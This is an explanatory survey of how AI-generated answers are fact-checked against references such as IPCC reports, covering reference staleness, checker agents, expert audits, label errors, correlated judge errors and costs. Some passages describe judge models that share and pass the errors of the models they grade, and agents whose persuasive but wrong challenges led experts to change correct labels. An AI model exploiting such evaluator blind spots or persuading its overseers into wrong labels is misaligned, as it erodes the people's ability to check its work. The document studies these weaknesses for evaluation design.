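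The unsettled group can also contain different problems. Under the prompt that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, the judge should answer "not enough evidence" both when it can't verify part of a claim and when sources disagree about it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a checker with a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence and a separate record of technical failures. But the checker also changes "supported" to "not enough information" if the judge doesn't report that the evidence covers the whole claim. A failed search can produce the same label, so even a carefully defined "not settled" doesn't prove that the reference has no finding.

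The meaning of a missing finding depends on the kind of reference. NASA's Exoplanet Archive gives every candidate planet a status, so if a planet isn't in it, astronomers probably haven't confirmed it. The IPCC doesn't try to list every fact about the climate, so a claim missing from its reports may still be true. But a statement that the evidence is weak is itself a finding. For example, the IPCC's finding B.5.3 gives low confidence to a sea level rise approaching 2 m by 2100, so it contradicts an answer that calls such a rise well established.

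### When the research has moved on

The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). The seventh cycle will end in 2029 or 2030. The sixth assessment's physical-science volume had a cut-off of January 2021, so by December 2026 it lacked almost six years of research. The Synthesis Report came out in 2023 but draws on the earlier volumes, so a checker that records only its publication date will treat the evidence as newer than it is.

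The IPCC also cites a shrinking share of the research published in time for each assessment. Al Khourdajie reports that the studies cited in the first assessment amounted to 60% of the climate studies in Web of Science, a large index of journals, while those cited in the sixth amounted to about 15%. Some of the fall may reflect a preference for better studies, but IPCC authors may also have missed important results. A correct claim from a 2018 paper can therefore be as hard to check against the sixth assessment as one from 2025.

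A finding with fixed dates, such as the 0.20 m rise in sea level between 1901 and 2018, will change only if scientists revise the measurements. If an answer gives a larger rise "since 1901" because it includes measurements up to 2025, a checker that ignores the end date will mark it wrong. The checker should compare the periods first and label the claim as newer than the reference.

Projections depend on assumptions that can become outdated. In 2026 the IPCC's decision to move away from its most extreme warming scenario led President Trump to claim that it had admitted its projections were wrong. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, from Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, describes the decision as a technical update. Dropping a scenario doesn't make the projection for it false. If emissions were very high, the likely sea-level rise would still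 be 0.63–1.01 m, according to B.5.3. But an answer that presents this range as what we should expect has become harder to defend, and someone who checks it only against B.5.3 won't find that out.

### Checking against the wider literature

A checker could avoid the cut-off by searching current research for itself. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested how well AI agents can do this. They collected 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain, and used the experts' decisions as the right answers. The agents had to find out from published papers whether scientists accept each claim, using three verdicts:

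- **Support:** the evidence directly backs the claim and is enough to conclude that it is true or very probably true.
- **Refute:** the evidence contradicts the claim, or a thorough search finds nothing that substantiates it.
- **Uncertain:** the evidence is relevant but too ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting to decide.

The second definition treats a lack of evidence as grounds for rejection. Ai and colleagues explain that "refute" means there is no warrant for accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. This rule makes sense for a database editor deciding whether to list a protein interaction, but it would be a poor one for checking answers against an IPCC report, because it would count the claim about insurers as refuted.

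An old reference database can also mislead a checker. ConnectomeDB lists pairs of molecules that carry signals between cells. Its 184 supported claims in the test are pairs that its editors added in 2025, and its 121 refuted claims are pairs that they removed from the 2020 edition, for reasons such as retracted papers or a signal in the wrong direction. A checker using the 2020 edition would have found nothing on the supported claims and accepted all the refuted ones. Ai and colleagues deliberately chose entries that had changed, so the test doesn't show how quickly the whole database goes out of date.

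On ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR, a database of protein interactions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts on 60.3% of claims when it read one abstract that experts had selected. When it read five abstracts from a short search, it agreed on 52.2%, which is lower than the score of about 55% it would have got by answering "support" every time. The model often found no clear support in the abstracts and answered "refute".

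Ai and colleagues' agent, ProClaim, searches repeatedly. It extracts relevant facts from each paper, notes whether they support the claim, and stores them in a file outside the model's working text. A small trained model estimates whether there is enough evidence. If there isn't, the agent looks for what is missing, for up to four rounds. They compared ProClaim with two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, which had the same search tools and also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

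| Database and subject | Supported / refuted claims | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB, signals between cells | 184 / 121 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| SIGNOR, protein interactions | 38 / 63 | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| ExTRI, gene regulation | 49 / 76 | 72% | 82% | 79% |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive, planets | 55 / 47 | 66% | 55% | 57% |
| NUBASE, states of atomic nuclei | 77 / 8 | 52% | 22% | 19% |
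| All claims | 403 / 315 | 73% | 68% | 68% |

The percentages show how often each agent agreed with the experts, and "uncertain" always counts as disagreement. This especially lowers the NUBASE scores, since Claude Code answered "uncertain" for 65% of those claims and Codex for 59%. Without the uncertain verdicts, overall agreement is about 83% for ProClaim, 82% for Claude Code and 79% for Codex. ProClaim's lead over Claude Code therefore comes mostly from answering "uncertain" less often.

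The stored facts seem to help. On a sample of 200 claims, the model agreed with the experts 77% of the time using the facts ProClaim extracted, 70% using the full papers where available, and 65% using the abstracts. All the agents ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger models were available by late 2026, so these scores are not an upper limit. Ai and colleagues also removed many claims that a small model could answer from memory, which made the test harder than ordinary use. Still, an agent that disagrees with the experts on about a quarter of claims is a weak replacement for an existing assessment.

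### When authorities disagree

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a 140-page report whose summary claims that warming from carbon dioxide "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed". Carbon Brief, a climate news website, calls this claim inaccurate. The energy secretary had picked the report's five authors, who finished it in two months. Climate scientists accused them of factual errors and selective use of data. That September, the US National Academies released a consensus report by sixteen researchers. *Credible climate planning* discusses both reports.

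A checker that used only the department's report would wrongly pass the claim about economic damage. Adding that one weak report to a collection of IPCC documents could make a well-supported finding look disputed, because the rules in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* require a verdict of "conflicting evidence" when passages support opposite conclusions.

Evaluators therefore have to decide which authorities count before they see the verdicts. How the experts worked is a better guide than official status, since a government published the disputed report. The relevant criteria include who chose the experts, who reviewed the drafts and whether the authors had to answer criticism. These criteria favour the IPCC over the Department of Energy, though a careful process can still produce errors.

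Careful medical bodies sometimes disagree. If one society diagnoses high blood pressure from 130/80 and another from 140/90, an answer that calls 135/85 high agrees with the first guideline and contradicts the second. Averaging the two verdicts would be meaningless, so the checker should give a separate verdict for each named guideline. If the patient's country determines which guideline applies, the question should state the country.

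### When layers of one report differ

The parts of a single report can agree on the numbers but emphasise different ones. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) compared the Technical Summaries of all six IPCC assessments with the Summaries for Policymakers, and compared the Summaries for Policymakers with coverage in ten large American and British newspapers and other outlets. Language models scored about 114,000 matched pairs of claims.

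Both steps shifted the emphasis towards more severe outcomes, while staying within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from stressing the high-impact end of a range. For example, "0.63–1.01 m" might become "up to a metre". Dropping statements of uncertainty contributed less, and selecting the worst emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing.

In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke reports that GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored the change in severity from −2 to +2. Between the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers, the average shift was 4–13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and the press added another 5–9%. A 13% shift is only 0.26 points, as would happen if about one claim in four moved up one step and the rest stayed the same.

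Pielke, who has long criticised the use of extreme emissions scenarios in climate research, welcomes the study but calls it preliminary, because it is a preprint and its data aren't yet available. He also argues that it underestimates the effect of scenarios. When a range combines several scenarios, its upper end comes from the most extreme one, so the study counts emphasis on that end as severity even though it results from the choice of scenario.

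Pielke goes too far in arguing that the study refutes the view that climate scientists understate their findings, a tendency that Brysse and colleagues called "erring on the side of least drama" in 2013. Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with other summaries, so the Technical Summary could be too cautious about the evidence even if the Summary for Policymakers is more severe. Pielke also goes too far in calling the measured shift a minimum for the whole process, because the earlier stages could push in either direction.

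The scoring itself may be biased. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, reports that language models tend to overestimate the effects of climate change compared with expert consensus. This finding is about the models' own assessments, not their comparisons of two texts, but three models could share a bias that affects both. Stressing severe outcomes isn't always a distortion, because governments need to prepare for them.

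Others suspect the opposite bias. LSE's *The Daily Mail is still promoting climate change denial* notes that the Summary for Policymakers is arguably conservative, since the governments that approve it include major fossil fuel producers, and some governments have had statements removed or changed. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias such summaries. Both views could be partly right. Galiani and colleagues compared matched pairs of claims, one from each layer, so their results probably wouldn't include a finding that governments removed altogether.

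This matters little when checking individual claims, because a figure inside the accepted range agrees with both layers. It matters more for coverage, because a rubric drafted only from the Summary for Policymakers may give points for the upper end of a range and none for the lower end. Rubric writers should therefore compare the rubric with the Technical Summary and the relevant chapter, and include the whole range.

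### Choosing between a fixed reference and the literature

Keeping the reference fixed makes scores comparable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the evidence source affected scores more than any of the five training methods it tested did.

A fixed reference also makes someone accountable for the standard. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues describe the IPCC's role as producing a consensus with scientific authority and political legitimacy. In one future they imagine, interest groups use AI to write "shadow versions" of its reports from the same papers, and readers choose the version they like. A checker that assesses the literature itself invites the same suspicion as these shadow versions, because nobody outside the project has agreed to its conclusions.

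The literature is the better source when no assessment covers the subject, or when the question is explicitly about recent results. It can also help with claims the assessment leaves unsettled. But one new paper shouldn't overturn an IPCC finding, because the IPCC weighed many studies to reach it. The checker can keep its verdict and attach the paper as a reason for experts to look again.

When the IPCC publishes its seventh assessment, evaluators will need to switch references. If they have kept the old answers, they can check them against both editions to see how much of any change in scores comes from the new report.

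## How far do automatic verdicts agree with experts, and are the experts right?

Developers usually test a checker on claims that people have already labelled and report how often its verdicts match the labels.

An agreement rate can hide lopsided errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model and two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. The judge agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of the answers. It rejected an answer they accepted in 10.8% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 0.9%. As a result, the judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with the researchers' 72%. The judge tended to be too strict with answers that were correct but not very specific.

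Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On average, the largest judge model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Random clicking doesn't explain this, because each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four. But although the crowd workers agreed with one another, their ratings hardly varied with which program had written the summary, so they were useless for finding the best program.

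Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores when they rated the second time. Experts can also disagree with each other, as the younger researchers and senior scientists in CLINB did about GPT-5.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

In 2024 the developers of SAFE, which looks up each claim with Google, reported that it did better than human annotators. They compared its verdicts on 16,011 facts with the annotators' labels from an earlier dataset, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, the annotators in 19 and neither in the other five.

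If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all the facts, and the reverse was true for about 5%. If both were also right on the 72% where they agreed, SAFE would be about 93% accurate and the annotators about 77%. The sample included only disagreements, so it can't be used to check that second assumption.

The developers called this performance "superhuman". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises exaggerated claims about the technology. He objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker.

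The objection matters even more for specialist subjects. One sentence from a search result can often settle an everyday fact, but checking a claim about ice-sheet models may require details from several papers. The SAFE study couldn't show whether the checker would match specialists on such claims, or how often the specialists would be right.

### Specialists and hidden test claims

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists directly, using doctoral students in fields such as public health and environmental engineering who each had at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and AI research agents answered them with long reports. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and labelled about 40 sentences from each as supported, inconclusive or contradicted.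 They judged the sentences against the scientific literature as a whole, not just the sources the report cited.

Huang and colleagues had hidden 143 test claims with known answers among these sentences. The students knew that they had to pass these hidden tests to receive full pay, but they didn't know which sentences were the tests.

For 120 of the test claims, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and added an error. This is much easier than finding an existing error, because nobody has to search the literature to know the sentence is wrong. They copied the kinds of mistakes they had seen research agents make. One test claim swapped the names of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so each paper got credit for the other's finding. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called persistence the primary factor associated with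 language learners' listening scores, when the study had only found it to be one of the factors.

The other 23 test claims were true. Each made a narrow point and cited a source, and both a language model and a person had confirmed that the source supported the claim. After the students saw how the researchers had made the test claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

Working alone, the students labelled only 87 of the 143 test claims (60.8%) correctly. Because 120 of those claims were planted errors, the score mostly measures how often the students noticed an error. They missed between 33 and 56 of them, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they labelled correctly. Calling every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%, but the students couldn't have known to do that, because most of the ordinary sentences around the test claims were sound. We can't tell from this score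 how accurate they were on those ordinary sentences. The test used 15 reports, at three per student, which suggests that only about five students took part.

### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a single round of expert labels isn't reliable enough for testing a checker. They propose a procedure called audit-then-score, in which the labels can change:

1. An AI agent, the "challenger", checks every claim and gives a verdict with reasons.
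2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label if the challenger has the better case.
4. The researchers score the challenger against the revised labels.

The students audited challenges to their own labels. The researchers warned them that both they and the agents had made mistakes, but didn't say how good each agent was. SmolAgents, the first challenger, is a general-purpose agent that can search the web. DeepFact-Eval is Huang and colleagues' own checker.

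| Round | Challenger | Test claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

By the last round, the students had caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors. Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the claims again.

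Huang and colleagues then used the revised labels to compare checkers on all 621 claims in the test. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for papers and summarises them. It then uses specific questions to look in each paper for details that the summary may have left out, and searches again if it still has too little evidence. GPT-Researcher is an agent for writing research reports that they repurposed as a checker. All three checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1. The last column contains estimates worked out from the figures in the paper.

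| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 23% |

SAFE scored lower than a program that accepted every claim, which would have scored about 60%. SAFE reads short extracts from search results and tends to reject a claim when they don't contain the answer. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake, often accepting a claim because it has found papers on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval has about the same false support rate as SAFE but correctly accepts more than twice as many of the supported claims.

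The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because it was the challenger in two of the rounds that revised the labels, while SAFE was never a challenger. This could account for some of DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead over GPT-Researcher, but probably not most of its 27-point lead over SAFE.

### Could a persuasive model sway the auditors?

The students may have accepted some challenges because the agent sounded convincing. If that happened often, the revised labels would mostly reflect the agents' conclusions, and later agents would score well by reaching the same ones.

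The hidden claims provide a partial check, since their answers don't depend on anyone's argument. Huang and colleagues break down the students' decisions in what appears to be the first audit round. The agent was wrong about 39 test claims. The students had labelled 23 of these correctly, and after seeing the agent's answer they kept the right label for 19 and switched to the wrong one for four. When the students had been wrong and the agent right, they corrected 32 of 40 labels.

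The agent misled the experts in about one in six of the cases where it could have. That is fairly reassuring, but SmolAgents was the weakest of the challengers, and a stronger agent's mistakes may be more convincing. The rise in accuracy in later rounds shows only that the agents corrected more labels than they made wrong. Only 23 of the test claims were true, too few to show how easily an agent could persuade an expert to reject a true claim.

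The students and the agent were both wrong about the remaining 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Both had presumably given the same verdict on most of these claims, so there was no dispute to audit.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how different forms of AI help affect people's fact-checking. Paid online raters checked sentences written by Google's Gemini, limited to those an AI checker was unsure about. Seeing the checker's search results and quotations from sources raised the raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

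As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the checker's confidence in it, made them less accurate overall.

The students in Huang and colleagues' study saw the agents' verdicts and reasoning, the kind of help that misled raters in Jain and colleagues' study. Specialists may be harder to mislead, but it seems safer to show auditors only the evidence until they have recorded their own verdicts.

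### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Ordinary test sets contain bad labels too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 sets, including the 11 that make up LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked each claim against its document, and at least one disagreed with the human label on 40% of the claims. Judge models then assessed the reasoning behind these disagreements and kept 344 claims where that reasoning seemed complete and sound. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these by hand.

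They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 claims), 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%) and only 68 cases where the model was mistaken. In one ambiguous case, the document and the claim used different names for the same football club, "United" and "the Red Devils". Only a reader who knows the nickname would say that the document supports the claim.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the checkers. The table shows the top four before the changes, with their F1 scores.

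| Checker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) |
| Qwen 32B, trained for reasoning | 70.8% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) |

MiniCheck matched the original labels on ambiguous claims much more often than o1 did, and it lost that advantage when Seo and colleagues removed those claims. But their method may favour general language models such as o1. It could find a bad label only where at least one such model disagreed with the label, so any mistakes that the models shared with the human labellers remain in the data. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had found the errors, but o1 and Claude probably make many of the same judgements.

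Huang and colleagues also found doubtful labels when they ran DeepFact-Eval on older test sets. It disagreed with 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, where leading checkers score only around 60%. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. SciFact, a set of scientific claims, labels "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported by the evidence. In that same evidence, people with a rare mutation in the gene had roughly double the odds of breast cancer, although the estimate was imprecise.

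Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a checker's score but never lower it, because the review misses claims on which the checker and the label are both wrong. A fairer review would also include a random sample of claims on which they agree.

### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge model is most likely to pass an unsupported claim if it has learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Suppose 80% of the claims from each of two models are supported, and the judge accepts 90% of the supported claims from both. The judge also accepts 20% of the first model's unsupported claims, but 50% of the second's, because the second model was trained on much the same text as the judge. The judge therefore gives the first model a score of 76% and the second 82%, although they are equally accurate.

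In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Kim and colleagues then used the answers of some models to grade the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong.

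Automatic grading can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model graded written answers from a small Qwen model and a large Llama model. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's. When the same questions were multiple choice, with known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

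The judges in these two studies had no reference. Giving a judge paragraph B.5.3 should help, but only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in a test with wrong ones and told judge models to grade by these new references. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

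Newer models may therefore have largely overcome this problem, but developers often use small, cheap models as judges. After a medical society revises a guideline, such a judge could pass an answer that contradicts the new version if the judge and the model being tested both learned the old recommendation in training.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 entailment questions and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

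effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions that had divided those people, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

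Combining different kinds of judges may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a decision model.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, using answers known to be correct. For a checker based on IPCC reports, climate scientists could label a sample of claims from each model compared. Hiding similar numbers of true and false test claims in the sample would show how far to trust the scientists' labels.

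## What does checking cost, and how does the cost grow as the questions widen?

Paying climate scientists to label claims from every model is expensive, and automatic checks cost money too. The bill for one answer is roughly

cost per answer = claims × (searches per claim × price of a search + model calls per claim × price of a call)

plus the cost of extracting the claims. With SAFE, the tool that looks up each claim on Google, this adds up quickly. *EAVer*, a paper from September 2026, counts up to 13 calls for a single relevant claim. SAFE makes two model calls to rewrite the claim and check that it is relevant, up to five more to write search queries, up to five searches, and a final model call for the verdict. An answer with 20 such claims could need 260 calls.

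VeriScore searches only once per claim. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, counted its calls for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore made 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 model calls to judge the claims. The whole process took about 100 seconds.

EAVer is also the name of a checker that learned to search less often. Its developers compared it with older tools on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers whose claims people had labelled. In the table, F1 is the average of the scores for supported and unsupported claims. The fees exclude model calls and assume 2.5 cents per search, the price *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used for a commercial search service.

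| Checker | Searches per answer | Search fees per answer | F1 | False support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | $2.67 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | $0.94 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | $0.90 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | $0.48 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | $0.39 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | $0.08 | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | $0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |

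(The search counts are averages over this test and a second one.)

More searching didn't make the checking more accurate here. SAFE cost over 30 times as much as EAVer in search fees and passed almost two thirds of the unsupported claims. EAVer did better but still passed more than a third of them. On the second test, VeriFastScore had a slightly lower false support rate than EAVer (38.3% against 41.6%), perhaps because it had trained on many more examples of the same kind.

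The comparison has weaknesses. EAVer's developers ran it and scored verdicts only on claims whose wording a program could match to that of human-labelled claims. FActScore splits answers so finely that few of its claims matched. EAVer's prompt also gives the approximate number of claims in the answer, a hint that nobody could supply in ordinary use.

Searching an IPCC report instead of the web incurs no search fee, because the report is indexed on the developers' own computers. This would remove most of the gap between $2.67 and $0.08. The developers would still pay for model calls, and the number of calls depends on how many claims the checker handles separately.

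### Fewer searches, fewer calls

To save money, EAVer first lists the claims, marks each with its main subject and a confidence level of high, medium or low, and groups the claims that share a subject. If every claim in a group is marked high, it gives the verdicts from memory. Otherwise it runs one search for the whole group, writes a one-line note of what it found, and uses the note for all the claims in the group. The note stays in the model's working text, so the model can use it for later claims too.

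The developers switched off each of these features in turn and ran FaStFact-Bench again:

| Version | Searches per answer | Tokens written per answer | F1 | False support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EAVer | 4.1 | 2,474 | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| Without grouping | 6.4 | 4,821 | 71.8% | 39.4% |
| Without reuse of evidence | 5.7 | 4,260 | 72.4% | 40.3% |
| Without skipping confident claims | 7.7 | 4,058 | 72.2% | 36.1% |

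Each feature reduced the number of searches without lowering accuracy on this test, and grouping and reuse apparently improved the verdicts. All three still carry risks for a checker that works from a reference assessment.

Grouping relies on one search to find the evidence for several claims. Suppose an answer gives the sea-level rise between 1901 and 2018 and the projected rise under very high emissions. Both claims are about sea level, so they would fall into the same group. But the IPCC gives the past rise in paragraph A.1.7 and the projection in B.5.3, and a single search might return only one of them. The checker would then mark the other claim as unsupported or, worse, compare it with a figure for the wrong period.

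When claims share an evidence note, a mistake in the note can affect all of them. If EAVer shortened B.5.3 to "0.63–1.01 m by 2100", it would lose the emissions scenario and the baseline, and every claim in the group that depended on either could get the wrong verdict. Storing the passage itself would be safer, and B.5.3 is short enough that this would add little to the cost.

Skipping high-confidence claims is the riskiest of the three, because the checker may never look at any evidence for them and some of its verdicts are wrong. In the second test, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1% of the claims it had marked high-confidence, 67.3% of the medium ones and 80.4% of the low ones. Its developers suggest that medium-confidence claims often sound familiar, so the searches are broad and return confusing pages, while low-confidence claims often contain rare names that are easy to search for.

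A verdict from memory also doesn't test whether the reference supports the answer, and it may rest on a guideline that has since changed. Claude Opus 4.8 came within two points of EAVer's F1 without searching, but its 72.2% measures how well it remembers facts. With an indexed reference, a search costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to skip it.

VeriFastScore saves money by checking the whole answer at once. It uses each sentence as a search query before extracting any claims, then puts the answer and all the search results, about 186 short extracts on average, into one prompt. A small Llama model lists the claims and judges them all in a single pass. This made it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

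Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore to reproduce VeriScore's output, so they measured success by how closely the two agree. For 66% of VeriScore's claims, VeriFastScore produced the same claim with the same verdict. It gave a different verdict on 17.6% and missed 15%. VeriScore searches the web for claims, while VeriFastScore searches for sentences. VeriFastScore's searches found only 17% of the pages that VeriScore's did, and about 40% of claims had no page in common, although different pages may contain the same facts.

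Despite these differences, the two tools largely agreed on which models were more accurate. The correlation between their scores was 0.94 for model averages and 0.80 for single answers, evidently because many of the differences cancel out over hundreds of answers. A developer who wants to rank ten models can therefore use the fast tool, but someone who wants to find the wrong sentence in a particular answer should probably use the slower one.

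FaStFact, another tool designed to save money, extracts claims from larger blocks of text and settles some of them by confidence before it searches. According to Wang and colleagues, it then spends some of the savings on reading longer parts of documents, which provide better evidence than the short extracts that search engines show. That seems sensible for scientific claims, since a short extract can easily omit a baseline year.

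### Writing is cheaper than checking

Huang, Wu and colleagues used seven language models to write articles containing misinformation and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check them on the web. On average, writing an article cost 1.45 cents and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. Search fees made up 11.46 cents of the checking cost, or between four and five searches at 2.5 cents each. The rest paid for the text the agent read and wrote.

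The ratio varied enormously between models:

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 cents | 16.87 cents | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 cents | 20.67 cents | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |

The cost of checking hardly changed, because the same agent did it each time. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost went above 100 only for the two cheapest writers, and a cheaper checker would lower it. Articles written to mislead may also take more work to check than ordinary answers about the climate. The figures are approximate, because Huang and colleagues estimated the model's share of the checking cost from the length of its transcripts.

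Still, checking every answer this way would multiply the costs of a company that runs a cheap chatbot. If the chatbot wrote a million answers a day at Grok's price, writing them would cost about $1,300 and checking them about $216,000. Checking a sample is much more realistic. A sample of 1,000 answers a day would cost $216 to check and would be enough to notice a large drop in quality, though nearly all the wrong answers would reach users unchecked.

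### What costs once, and what costs every time

Preparing and indexing a report is a one-time cost for each edition, and developers can then check any number of answers against it. Training a checker is also a one-time cost. EAVer, for example, was trained on 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, and twenty people checked a random sample of them.

Training such a checker pays off only if it checks enough answers. EAVer saves about 31 cents per answer in search fees compared with VeriFastScore, so if training cost $5,000 (an invented figure), the savings would cover it after about 16,000 answers. Compared with SAFE, the savings would cover it after fewer than 2,000.

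Other costs rise with every answer, mostly in proportion to the number of claims. They recur in full when a new model comes out, but they involve very little human work, so testing an eleventh model on questions that ten others have already answered is fairly cheap.

Adding a new subject takes far more work. If a test about climate change expands to diabetes, someone has to choose among the available guidelines, prepare them for searching, find doctors to check whether the program's verdicts make sense, and write any rubrics from scratch. CLINB involved 63 people in preparing answers and rubrics for about 180 questions, and none of those rubrics would apply to diabetes.

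Adding a new subject from the same report takes less work because it can share an index. A checker that already handles sea level can look up glaciers or crop yields in other IPCC chapters. But sea-level specialists may not be the right people to write rubrics about crops, and a search that works well in one chapter may do badly in another with different vocabulary.

### How many questions does a score need?

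Each subject also needs enough questions of its own. Suppose an answer passes if it contains no unsupported claims, and 80% of a model's answers pass. Evaluators can ask only a sample of all possible questions, so their result will be a little off by chance. The number of questions they need is

questions = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the share of answers that pass and *m* is the margin of error. The figure 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of every 100 samples would come within the margin. With *p* = 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, the result is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 questions. A margin of 2.5 points takes about 984, because halving the margin always takes four times as many questions.

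If evaluators want one overall score for a test with 50 subjects, 246 questions chosen at random across all subjects are still enough. But that leaves about five questions per subject, so each subject's score would have a margin of around 35 points. To report each subject separately with a margin of 5 points, they need 246 questions per subject, or 12,300 in total.

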